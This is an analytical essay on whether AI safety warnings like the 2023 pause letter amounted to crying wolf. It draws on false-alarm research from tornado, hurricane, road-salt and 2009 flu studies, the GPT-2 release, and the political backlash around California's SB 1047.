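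One of his readers asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless, and someone else answered with an example that has a deadline. If you are 99 percent sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, and every day is equally likely, your confidence should fall to about 50 percent after 990 days without it. Most of the fall comes near the end. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can properly call that forecast a false alarm before 2043.

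All this concerns how people should respond to false alarms, which may differ from how they have responded to actual ones. If they do overreact, warners have a reason to save their credibility for when they need it most. A commenter on the wolf essay accepted that reason but thought people should also criticise the overreaction, so that warners would not have to put up with it forever.

### A search for failed predictions

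At a public discussion in December 2024, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Soon afterwards, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, looked for the predictions that had supposedly failed.

The writer, who shares those worries, first checked five published accusations of crying wolf, and none cited a specific prediction that had turned out false. The pause letter gave no date for a disaster, and neither did two other well-known warnings from 2023, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time. The writer then asked on Twitter for examples, and nobody supplied one that was both specific and clearly wrong. Some people cited OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2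 in 2019, but the company feared misuse such as disinformation at the time.

The search did find proposals for regulation that started at very low levels of computing power. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, suggested in 2023 that models trained with as few as 10^23 operations could threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned. It wanted developers of such models to accept outside audits and withdraw any model they could not prove trustworthy. That threshold is about a two-hundredth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, was already above it. The activist group StopAI reportedly went further and demanded the deletion of all models above that threshold, though the writer could not confirm this.

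In January 2024, an opponent of such rules collected more examples. The Center for AI Safety had suggested that a US government agency define "powerful" systems partly by the same 10^23 figure, or by a score above 70 percent on a common multiple-choice test. The opponent argued that the duties attached to this definition would in effect have banned developers from releasing models like Llama 2 for anyone to download. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that most thresholds of this kind triggered measures such as legal liability, not a ban on the technology.

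The search was not very thorough, as its author admitted. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request on Twitter, and the author's followers mostly shared the author's views. The standard was also strict. The opponent's list includes a remark by Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. He reportedly thought the release of Llama 2 was more likely to cause over $1 billion in damage than under $1 million. He set no deadline, and damage from a freely available model is hard to trace, so the remark may not count as a falsified prediction, but it comes much closer than a threshold for regulation does.

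The search may also have come up empty because the claims were too vague to fail. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make that charge in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument they could respond to. They have a stake in the matter, since critics of the company they run say its work will destroy the world, but the complaint is reasonable. Someone who warns of disaster without ever giving a date can never be shown wrong, but listeners have no way to find out whether the warnings deserve trust. The person who ran the search conceded part of this, saying that Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates is either to his credit or a "ginormous cop-out", depending on your point of view.

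### Is asking for a precaution a kind of prediction?

The search found nothing largely because its author did not count calls for regulation as predictions. The critics mostly had such calls in mind, so whether the search answers them depends heavily on whether that distinction holds.

Logically, the absence of a disaster would not show that the call for a pause was wrong, because people take precautions against things that will probably not happen. In a footnote to the letter, the Future of Life Institute listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, as examples of work that society had restrained before. People don't generally treat the absence of a cloning disaster as evidence that a ban on human cloning has failed.

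Anyone who proposes a precaution is implicitly estimating the danger, because a precaution is justified only if the danger is big enough. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a pause, and the pause would certainly prevent it, the pause makes sense when the risk is above 0.1 percent. Tests may later show that the risk was far lower. A critic can then say that the proposal rested on an overestimate, even if nobody predicted a disaster.

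This criticism is stronger against the low thresholds than against the pause letter. By the time The Future Society published its report, developers had already released models above 10^23 operations, and people could study how those models behaved. The letter's signatories had no such models to study in March 2023. They are more open to criticism for the institute's insistence that it was already time to limit AI, which was a judgement about timing, though not a forecast.

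The distinction gives less protection in public argument. One of the five accusations, an opinion piece in Forbes, treated the 2023 warnings as claims of "immediate danger", which none of them were. The person who ran the search agreed that overly strict proposals add to the impression of crying wolf, and advised people who make them to say they are guarding against a possibility, not a certainty. The advocate who put the chance of doom at 90 percent disagreed, saying that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action. He thought that sounding too confident would damage advocates' credibility mainly with technical experts, and that the people who mattered now were voters and officials.

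## Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Weather forecasters have worried for decades that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, usually because no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts. Researchers have compared how people respond in places with more and fewer false alarms, but their results conflict.

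### Tornadoes and hurricanes

The most worrying figures come from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It found that, allowing for tornado strength and how much notice people had, more people died where a larger share of warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. The ranges reflect different ways of dividing the country and the years.

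Simmons and Sutter could only infer people's behaviour from the casualties. Two years later, Black and Ashley pointed out in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* that Simmons and Sutter had no direct evidence that false alarms made warnings less credible. Areas with many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons. In the mid-South, for example, darkness, forests and hills can hide a tornado, so forecasters may count some real tornadoes as false alarms and residents may have less time to react.

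*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports on interviews with about 800 people within a month of a tornado warning. For each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm rate, the odds that people sheltered rather than did nothing were about 5 percent lower. For ten extra points, they were nearly 40 percent lower.

But nearly two-thirds of these people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), although the true rate in most areas was above 50 percent. Their ratings also did not predict whether they took action. Perhaps people learn to ignore warnings without being able to say how many were false, or perhaps the counties differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result.

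A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2016), surveyed over 4,000 people across the southeastern United States and did not find the effect. About 88 percent of warnings in their counties over the previous five years had been false, but on average people guessed 39 percent. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had taken protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, possibly because people who follow the weather closely both notice false alarms and take shelter.

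Lim's team relied on people's memories of a past tornado, and the counties offered little contrast: about 30 percent of participants lived where every single warning had been false. Still, people did not sound fed up. They mostly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and 58 percent agreed that one would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions. (44 percent agreed that it would make them more critical.)

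Evacuating for a hurricane is much more disruptive than spending a few minutes in a basement. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Cutter interviewed 271 people outside shops in two South Carolina towns (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*). Forty-two percent had evacuated for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran.

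Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase does not prove that the first evacuation did no harm. Three-quarters of people made the same choice both times. The reasons people gave are better evidence than the increase. About a fifth said they would not leave for another hurricane, but only a few of them blamed false alarms. Most of the others thought their homes were safe or said they had to work.

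Dow concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. Among the people who said their next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2 percent said it would depend on an order from the governor or local officials. Two to three times as many people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source as named the governor's office. However, a single survey taken after both storms cannot show when officials lost credibility.

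People may stop trusting whoever gave the warning and still take the danger seriously if they can check it elsewhere. A legislator who had dismissed the signatories of the pause letter, for example, might still act on results from a government AI testing body, though such bodies barely existed when the letter was published in March 2023.

### An experiment with road salt

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing places that differ. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of pretend money, and leaving them bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer aid advised the students each night, and the experimenters varied how readily it recommended salting.

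*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results for the 354 students in the analysis. A compliance score of 1 means that students made the advised choice no more often than students without advice would have.

| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
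|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the aid more when it raised fewer false alarms, which fits the fable. But they followed it least when its alarm threshold was highest, perhaps because it then missed too many frosts. Raising the threshold from 20 percent to 30 percent had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

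Telling students the probability of frost helped more. At the 20 percent threshold, including the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Trust also rose, though that increase could be due to chance. This supports the advice in the last section that people who issue warnings should say how likely they think the danger is.

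Giving the probability of a small risk can make people less likely to take a worthwhile precaution. In an earlier version of the experiment, some nights had only about a 17 to 23 percent chance of frost, but salting was still worth the money. On those nights, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a forecast temperature. Similarly, someone who honestly tells a legislator that the next AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe may keep their credibility but fail to get a precaution that is worth taking.

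The experiment covers a narrow range. Even the best version of the aid was right less than half the time, and the worst was right about a third of the time. Students also found out every night whether the advice had been correct. When campaigners warn of a 1 percent risk, the event fails to happen far more often than the aid was wrong, and they may wait years to learn the outcome.

### Why the results differ

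Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the false alarms that happen with the ones people notice. Residents of the Southeast noticed fewer than half of the false alarms in their area. In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the National Weather Service made more errors trusted it less and were less inclined to respond to future warnings.

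This difference matters a lot in politics. Nobody gains much by reminding people of a tornado that never came, but an AI company or investor may gain a lot by reminding legislators that GPT-4 didn't cause a catastrophe. Opponents can also blame warners for other people's failed forecasts, as Sacks did. Legislators could therefore easily overestimate the number of false alarms about AI, even though people underestimate the number about tornadoes.

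Whether people keep listening also depends on how much they lose by obeying. In LeClerc's earlier experiment, nearly 60 percent of the advice to salt was a false alarm, and students abandoned it after an average of only three nights. Each false alarm had visibly wasted their money. Sheltering from a tornado takes little time or money, which may be why people put up with so many false alarms. The companies that would have lost money in a pause were also well placed to complain about it afterwards.

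A false alarm also does less damage when people can see a good reason for it. When Trainor's team asked people to define a false alarm, the largest group described a reasonable warning about weather that then changed. But 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason, and some of them suspected lies. Forecasters seldom correct this impression, because they have no official way to tell the public that a warning was false or why.

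Careless or unexplained false alarms can lead people to stop responding, as happened in Carnation, Washington. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a siren there that is supposed to warn residents if a dam above the town fails. It sounded by mistake eight times in four years. In 2020 people fled in their cars, but when the mayor drove to the evacuation site after later alarms, nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

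The dam at Carnation was never about to fail, but the South Carolina hurricanes were real, and people could see on television how close the storms had come. When a year passes without an AI disaster, even experts can't easily tell whether there was no danger, as in Carnation, or a near miss, as in South Carolina. Published tests can help because they show what a model came close to doing, but few legislators will read them unless someone explains them.

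It is also easier to keep believing in a familiar hazard after a false alarm. Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, because they hit some towns even when they miss others. No legislator has seen an AI catastrophe, so a false alarm may make legislators doubt the danger itself as well as the forecast. On the other hand, the risk from tornadoes is much the same from year to year, so last year's false alarms are a fair guide to this year's. Past false alarms are a much poorer guide to a danger that grows, like the drug dose in Alexander's example.

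Failing to warn can also do harm. American forecasters reduced the share of false tornado warnings from 73 percent in 2011 to 70 percent in 2015. Over the same years, the share of tornadoes they detected fell from 75 to 58 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* reports that people later judged an evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in 1976–77 justified, although the feared eruption never came, whereas failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism. Safety researchers would have avoided ridicule by saying nothing in 2023, but they would have had a much worse problem if the next model had been dangerous.

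### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The 2009 swine flu pandemic is closer to the AI case, because the warnings came from public authorities, called for expensive measures and soon became controversial. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic in June. Governments ordered millions of vaccine doses, many of which arrived after infections had peaked, and the disease was much milder than officials had feared.

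Bangerter, Krings and colleagues were already running a survey about bird flu in Switzerland when the outbreak began, and they questioned the same 602 people in spring 2009 and spring 2010 (*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, 2012). Over that year, people came to trust seven of the eight institutions in the survey less, including the Swiss government and the media. Trust fell most for the WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations. By 2010, 79 percent thought the media had exaggerated the risk, and 67 percent of those asked thought the government had pressed people too hard to get vaccinated.

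The pandemic's mildness was probably only part of the reason. Early in 2010, just before the second round of the survey, the press covered allegations of conflicts of interest between the WHO and drug companies. In the survey, 44 percent agreed that the government had played up the crisis to use up its stocks of the flu drug Tamiflu. These people doubted both the competence and the motives of those who had warned them. AI warnings are open to the same suspicion about motives, since some come from people and companies with a stake in the industry.

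It is less clear whether the lost trust changed what people did. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions* reviews an Italian survey of 1,010 adults from early 2010, which found that people who trusted the institutional response were more willing to accept the swine flu vaccine. In France only 7.5 percent of people had been vaccinated by December 2009, according to *The 2009 pandemic H1N1 influenza vaccination in France*, but that was during the pandemic, before anyone could look back on it as a false alarm.

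Bangerter and colleagues feared that the worst effects would come in later outbreaks, when people might ignore official advice. But their data end in spring 2010, and neither the Italian nor the French survey followed people into later flu seasons. The evidence from 2009 that trust falls after a false alarm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people then fail to respond to a real danger.

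Even the first half may not fully apply to AI. Flu pandemics end within a year or two, so the public could judge the warnings quickly. The pause letter's supporters can reasonably say that it is too early to judge the warnings about AI, though that may annoy legislators who want to know when they can stop worrying.

### GPT-2, the model "too dangerous to release"

The nearest precedent in AI is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and released only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing, but it did not warn of a catastrophe. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the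 work.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had published a copy of about the same size. Machine-written spam and propaganda did become common some years later, once people had much more capable models, so OpenAI had predicted the right kind of misuse but expected it to matter too soon.

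Headlines called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" from the start, and people remember it that way. They forget that OpenAI gave a modest list of possible harms, released the model gradually and admitted it had doubts. The idea that GPT-2 was dangerous sounds absurd to people who have used a current chatbot, and critics were still bringing up the episode in 2026.

Careful wording may not stop people from discounting later warnings after a false alarm. OpenAI explained its reasons for withholding the full GPT-2 model and admitted that it was uncertain, which is roughly what the weather research recommends. But while LeClerc's students read the probabilities directly, most people learned about GPT-2 from a headline. Most legislators probably heard about the pause letter the same way.

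Lasting damage from the GPT-2 episode is harder to find. Four years later, tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, and governments began to discuss catastrophic risk from AI. They might have responded sooner or more strongly without the episode, but there is no sign that it stopped them from listening. OpenAI had also asked less of others than the institute did, since it held back only its own product, for nine months.

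Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI when it announced GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the episode in 2024. He had come to believe that in policy "a little goes a long way". He also thought advocates should choose a couple of ideas that would be good in any future and avoid staking everything on a confident model of one particular risk. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or temporarily shut down AI development worldwide.

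Clark's objections were more about power than lost trust. Governments rarely give power back, so he expected any authority they gained now to be the minimum they would hold later. He also thought people who expect AI to destroy humanity can fail to see how unpopular their proposals are and how unreasonable they sound to everyone else. He warned that in trying to raise an army to save the future, they also "create and equip an army from the present" that will fight them.

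Clark's point about power is in tension with the idea that advocates should save their political capital. If governments keep the powers they acquire, a restriction won in 2023 would still have been in force in 2026, when developers were reporting serious dangers. That is a reason to ask early, at least for someone who wants the restriction and has a real chance of getting it. Clark feared that such powers would last even if the danger proved small. His company would also have been one of the first to need a licence.

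Clark still stood by one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor how AI spreads and affects society and measure how its abilities are growing. He thought many disputes about AI policy came from different guesses about how fast particular abilities would improve. Measurements would not settle every dispute, but they would let legislators check a warning without having to trust the person who issued it, as the Weather Channel did for people on the South Carolina coast.

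## Did the call for a pause cause the political backlash that followed?

In 2024, Jack Clark warned that people trying to save the future were equipping an army to fight them. But investors, start-up founders and some politicians had already begun to speak out against AI regulation in the spring of 2023. It is less clear whether the pause letter prompted them. Strictly speaking, a backlash includes only opposition that would not have formed, or would have been weaker, without the call for a pause.

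### How publicity might block a law

In a debate that Ben West hosted in autumn 2023, a contributor who preferred a conditional pause predicted that a successful public campaign for a pause would create pressure for a cruder policy. The contributor thought a campaign gets only about five words of the public's attention, which is enough for "Pause AI" but not for a rule about which test results should trigger a halt.

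A campaign would also make AI risk controversial, because hardly anything reaches a large share of the public without controversy. Legislators can sometimes agree on an obscure subject that they could never agree on with voters watching, so a campaign might stop them from passing measures they would otherwise have passed. Laboratories would put their effort into safety work that looked good to the public, and at the extreme might replace their safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff.

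The contributor was only moderately confident about this, and said that the extra will to act created by public pressure is a huge advantage. The contributor worried mainly about the effect on laboratories, and was unsure how much controversy and deadlock would matter.

### The first opponents

The letter did provoke some opposition directly. A week after it appeared, three policy researchers replied to it in R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*. They had just served on an AI commission for the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby. They argued that a pause would help China and delay advances in medicine and energy, and that governments could write new rules "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise".

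They told readers that the letter would freeze AI research and deployment, although it would have stopped only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Immediately after discussing the letter, they described Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on data centres, even at the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky had written in Time that the letter asked for too little. An extreme group can raise or lower support for moderates on its own side, which social scientists call a radical flank effect. Yudkowsky's proposal probably lowered support for the signatories, since readers read about both in the same paragraph.

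Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (also known as a16z), became a much more influential opponent. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, Andreessen (2023) called the fear of AI a moral panic and said that AI risk had become a cult. He borrowed a theory about Prohibition to divide supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "bootleggers", company heads who would profit from rules that kept out competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually won.

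Andreessen complained of "bizarre and extreme restrictions", from a ban on AI development to airstrikes. He linked there to a New York Times report on the pause letter, so he had clearly noticed it. But he had other targets too. He linked to a January 2023 New York Post story about rogue AI, published two months before the letter, to show that a panic was under way. Extinction was only one of five fears he discussed, and he wrote at length about censorship, unemployment and inequality.

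Andreessen told an interviewer later that month that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and the demands for regulation had got to the point where he "couldn't just let that continue" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The letter had contributed to those demands, but it was ten weeks old when his essay came out. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about its dangers. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction only a week before the essay.

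In October Andreessen published a manifesto with a list of enemy ideas. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), the list included existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility and tech ethics, and he thought people had been demoralising society with such ideas for six decades. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* highlights his claim that impeding AI is a kind of killing. Since he dated the campaign against technology to the 1960s, he would probably have opposed AI regulation without the letter. He also had grievances unrelated to AI. Kris Yotam's wiki's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires pushed him towards Donald Trump.

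### The fight over California's SB 1047

Opposition grew much larger in 2024, when California's legislature took up Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) explained that developers would have had to give the state their plans for preventing catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. The state could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

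SB 1047 would have let companies keep training models of any size if they took precautions. The contributor to the 2023 debate had expected opposition to shrink as proposals became less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm. The bill was less restrictive than the letter and more obviously tied to harm, yet it met far more organised resistance.

Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, argued the case against the bill for a16z, where he was a partner. He called catastrophic risk "largely science fiction" and compared it to Skynet, the rogue computer in the Terminator films, but he talked much more about money and competition. He expected the bill's computing threshold to cover start-ups within a few years, legal risk to crush freely shared "open source" models, and foreign rivals to keep going while America slowed itself down.

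a16z (2024) made drier, formal objections in an August letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. The firm said it managed holdings in nearly 100 AI developers and listed seven flaws in the bill, which concerned start-ups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open source. None involved the pause letter or claims about extinction. The firm also argued that the law already forbids making weapons of mass destruction, and that Chinese companies were catching up fast.

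Other opponents made similar complaints. *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital association NVCA, objected to compliance costs and to liability when other people misuse a model. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* quotes start-ups warning of a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024), a little over a year after Altman had asked Congress for regulation. Altman made that request about two months after the pause letter appeared, so the letter had evidently not turned OpenAI against regulation.

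Support for California's SB 1047 did not split along party lines. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the bill's supporters recalled that opponents tried to present it as the work of "nanny-state Democrats trying to crush progress". But Elon Musk and the Hollywood actors' union supported it, and some of California's best-known Democrats opposed it. Nancy Pelosi told KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wanted federal rules based on "empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024).

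The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. This suggests that the warnings of 2023 had not used up all credibility. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it lacked a basis in evidence about how AI was developing. He mentioned neither the pause letter nor extinction.

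A veto message gives an official's public reasons, and lobbying may have mattered more. Newsom began his by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an opponent of the bill thanks the people who helped defeat it, including Andreessen and his partner Martin Casado, as well as the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and other investors and founders. It also credits researchers such as Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, so the campaign was more than investors protecting their money. Some of these people sincerely thought the bill would damage open research.

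### Washington turns against AI safety

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Among other things, the order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a new order that described earlier policies as barriers to American innovation and called for AI free from ideological bias. The complaint about bias came from disputes about discrimination and free speech, in which the pause letter had played little part.

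J. D. Vance, the new vice president, told an AI summit in Paris that February that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when large established companies ask for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the companies, which is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers. Vance did not mention the pause letter. The companies he had in mind were asking for rules that would let them keep building, whereas the letter had asked them to stop.

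Opponents put large sums into elections only later. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with over $100 million. Its leaders said they were opposing people who wanted to slow AI down and burden it with a patchwork of state laws. States were considering hundreds of AI bills by then, and a month earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that much of the industry backed, which would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for years. That defeat gave the fund's backers a recent reason to act, in addition to any older resentment.

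| Date | Opponent | Pause letter | Talk of extinction or catastrophe | Cost, innovation or rivals abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | R Street | Main target | Attacks "dystopian" thinking | Lost benefits, China |
| June 2023 | Andreessen | Linked news report | Calls AI risk a cult | Competition from start-ups |
| June 2024 | Midha | Not mentioned | "Largely science fiction" | Start-ups, open source, foreign rivals |
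| August 2024 | a16z | Not among its seven objections | Not among its seven objections | Liability, start-ups, China |
| September 2024 | Newsom | Not mentioned | Accepts the risk of catastrophe | Innovation |
| January 2025 | Trump's order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | American innovation |
| February 2025 | Vance | Not mentioned | Dismisses "hand-wringing" | Jobs, growth, authoritarian rivals |

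The letter drops out of the argument after 2023, while money and competition appear throughout. But people choose their public arguments to persuade, and a governor is more likely to worry about start-ups leaving the state than about an old letter. The letter may also have had an effect that later documents don't show, if it helped create the image of the hysterical "doomer" that Midha and Vance could use without explaining it.

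### Amodei's explanation and two replies

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei blames much of the backlash on the people who gave the warnings. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through social media. They sounded like a religion or science fiction, and they "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He thinks this had already made a backlash inevitable, followed by polarisation and gridlock. By 2025, he says, politicians were thinking about AI's opportunities and not its risks, although the danger was much closer than before.

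The contributor to the 2023 debate had described almost the same sequence, from publicity to controversy to deadlock, before most of it took place, so Amodei isn't relying only on hindsight when he calls it inevitable.

Amodei did not name the pause letter or anyone else. A letter signed by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell doesn't closely fit his description of sensational social media accounts, though a halt to the industry's most advanced work could count as an extreme action. Harlan Stewart, one of the critics quoted by Zvi, complained that this vagueness let Amodei discredit his critics without saying which ones he meant. The vagueness also makes Amodei's claim hard to test, because nobody can check whether particular officials turned against regulation after hearing from particular people.

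Later in the essay Amodei gives a different explanation. He says that Anthropic asked only for limits on chip exports and for "judicious regulation", and that American policymakers largely rejected even these. He argues that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, which makes it hard for even the simplest measures to overcome "the political economy inherent in AI". If modest proposals from a leading AI company failed for that reason, extreme proposals from other people can't have been the main obstacle, though they may still have made things worse.

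Zvi attributed the backlash mainly to "a coordinated effort by power and economic interests" and called Andreessen a deliberate architect of it. He pointed out that Anthropic had argued against SB 1047 by calling for narrow, surgical rules, though he considered the bill remarkably surgical already. He also thought that if warnings are too restrained, at some point nobody hears them.

But Zvi also gave a second cause, the passage of time. People behaved as if not having died yet meant the danger had been exaggerated. This is very close to the loss of credibility from crying wolf that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2023. Zvi thinks such people are reasoning badly, and the arithmetic of small risks supports him, but people who give warnings lose trust whether or not their listeners reason well. His reply is therefore a better defense against the charge that the early warnings were unreasonable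 than against the charge that they damaged credibility.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent, agreed with Amodei that some people who warn of high risk are sensational and unreasonable, but objected that Amodei had lumped them in with everyone else who thinks the risk is high. He also distinguished evidence that would justify strong action by a reasonable government from evidence clear enough to bring about action without much backlash. On this view, a backlash shows that a demand came before most people could see the reason for it, not that the demand was wrong. Someone deciding when to use political capital still has to consider both whether a demand is right and whether people can see the reason for it.

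Opponents of regulation soon took up Amodei's account. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, quoted it with approval and hoped for an end to "doomer-driven reactionary laws". His examples, which had little to do with doom, included proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind people, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Frazier also reported that members of Congress from both parties kept asking him about exaggerated predictions, such as entire occupations disappearing immediately. If so, the legislators he met were still listening to alarming claims. If "doomer" can describe a rule about chatbot reminders, opponents would have used the word no matter what the signatories of the pause letter had asked for.

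### Would the opposition have formed anyway?

Most of the backlash would probably have happened without the call for a pause. Companies were resisting AI rules before the 2023 letter. In 2022, OpenAI had tried to persuade European officials that general-purpose models like GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the EU's planned AI Act. A firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers had good reason to fight SB 1047 even if no one had proposed a pause. The biggest efforts against regulation came in 2024 and 2025, when legislators had written bills, and opponents objected mostly to what was in them.

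The later bills gave opponents grievances that the letter had not. SB 1047 would have created legal liability, and some earlier proposals had set computing thresholds so low that they covered models already in use. Zvi, who supports regulation, thought several of those thresholds were a mistake. Andreessen Horowitz, on the opposing side, sometimes exaggerated. Lovely's *Lies and deception* recounts that in November 2023 the firm told Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers, had been "resolved". Casado later retracted the claim. Opponents willing to make such claims did not need the letter's supporters to give them a weak position to attack.

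The letter may still have contributed to the backlash. Andreessen said he spoke up because demands for regulation had reached Washington. Anyone who credits the letter with helping those demands get there must accept that it also helped provoke his opposition. The letter's defenders can reply that such opposition would have come whenever governments took an interest, so the letter only made it happen sooner.

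Bringing the political fight forward could have done harm or good. Opponents of regulation had more time to build alliances and raise money before developers began to report serious dangers. Supporters also had more time, which they used to find allies such as the actors' union. On the day of the veto, Scott Wiener's office quoted a co-sponsor from the Center for AI Safety's political arm as saying that SB 1047 had "inspired a national movement". The co-sponsor had good reason to sound positive after a defeat, but the unions and senators who later opposed federal limits on state laws give the remark some support.

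Even a small share of the blame could matter. Suppose the whole opposition movement lowered the chance of adequate restrictions later by ten percentage points. If the letter caused one fortieth of this, it lowered that chance by 0.25 points, which would cancel the entire direct benefit of calling for a pause in the earlier example, where the next models carried a 1 percent risk. An equally small share of the credit for whatever governments did in response would offset this harm. Nobody can measure either share that precisely.

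The predicted deadlock happened only in part. Congress passed no broad law on AI safety between 2023 and 2025, but it had also failed for years to pass a general online privacy law, and nobody had demanded a pause there. In California, where the fight was loudest, the legislature passed SB 1047 but the governor vetoed it. The Republican platform and Vance's speech fit the prediction of polarisation, but the split among Democrats over SB 1047 and the Senate's 99-to-1 vote do not.

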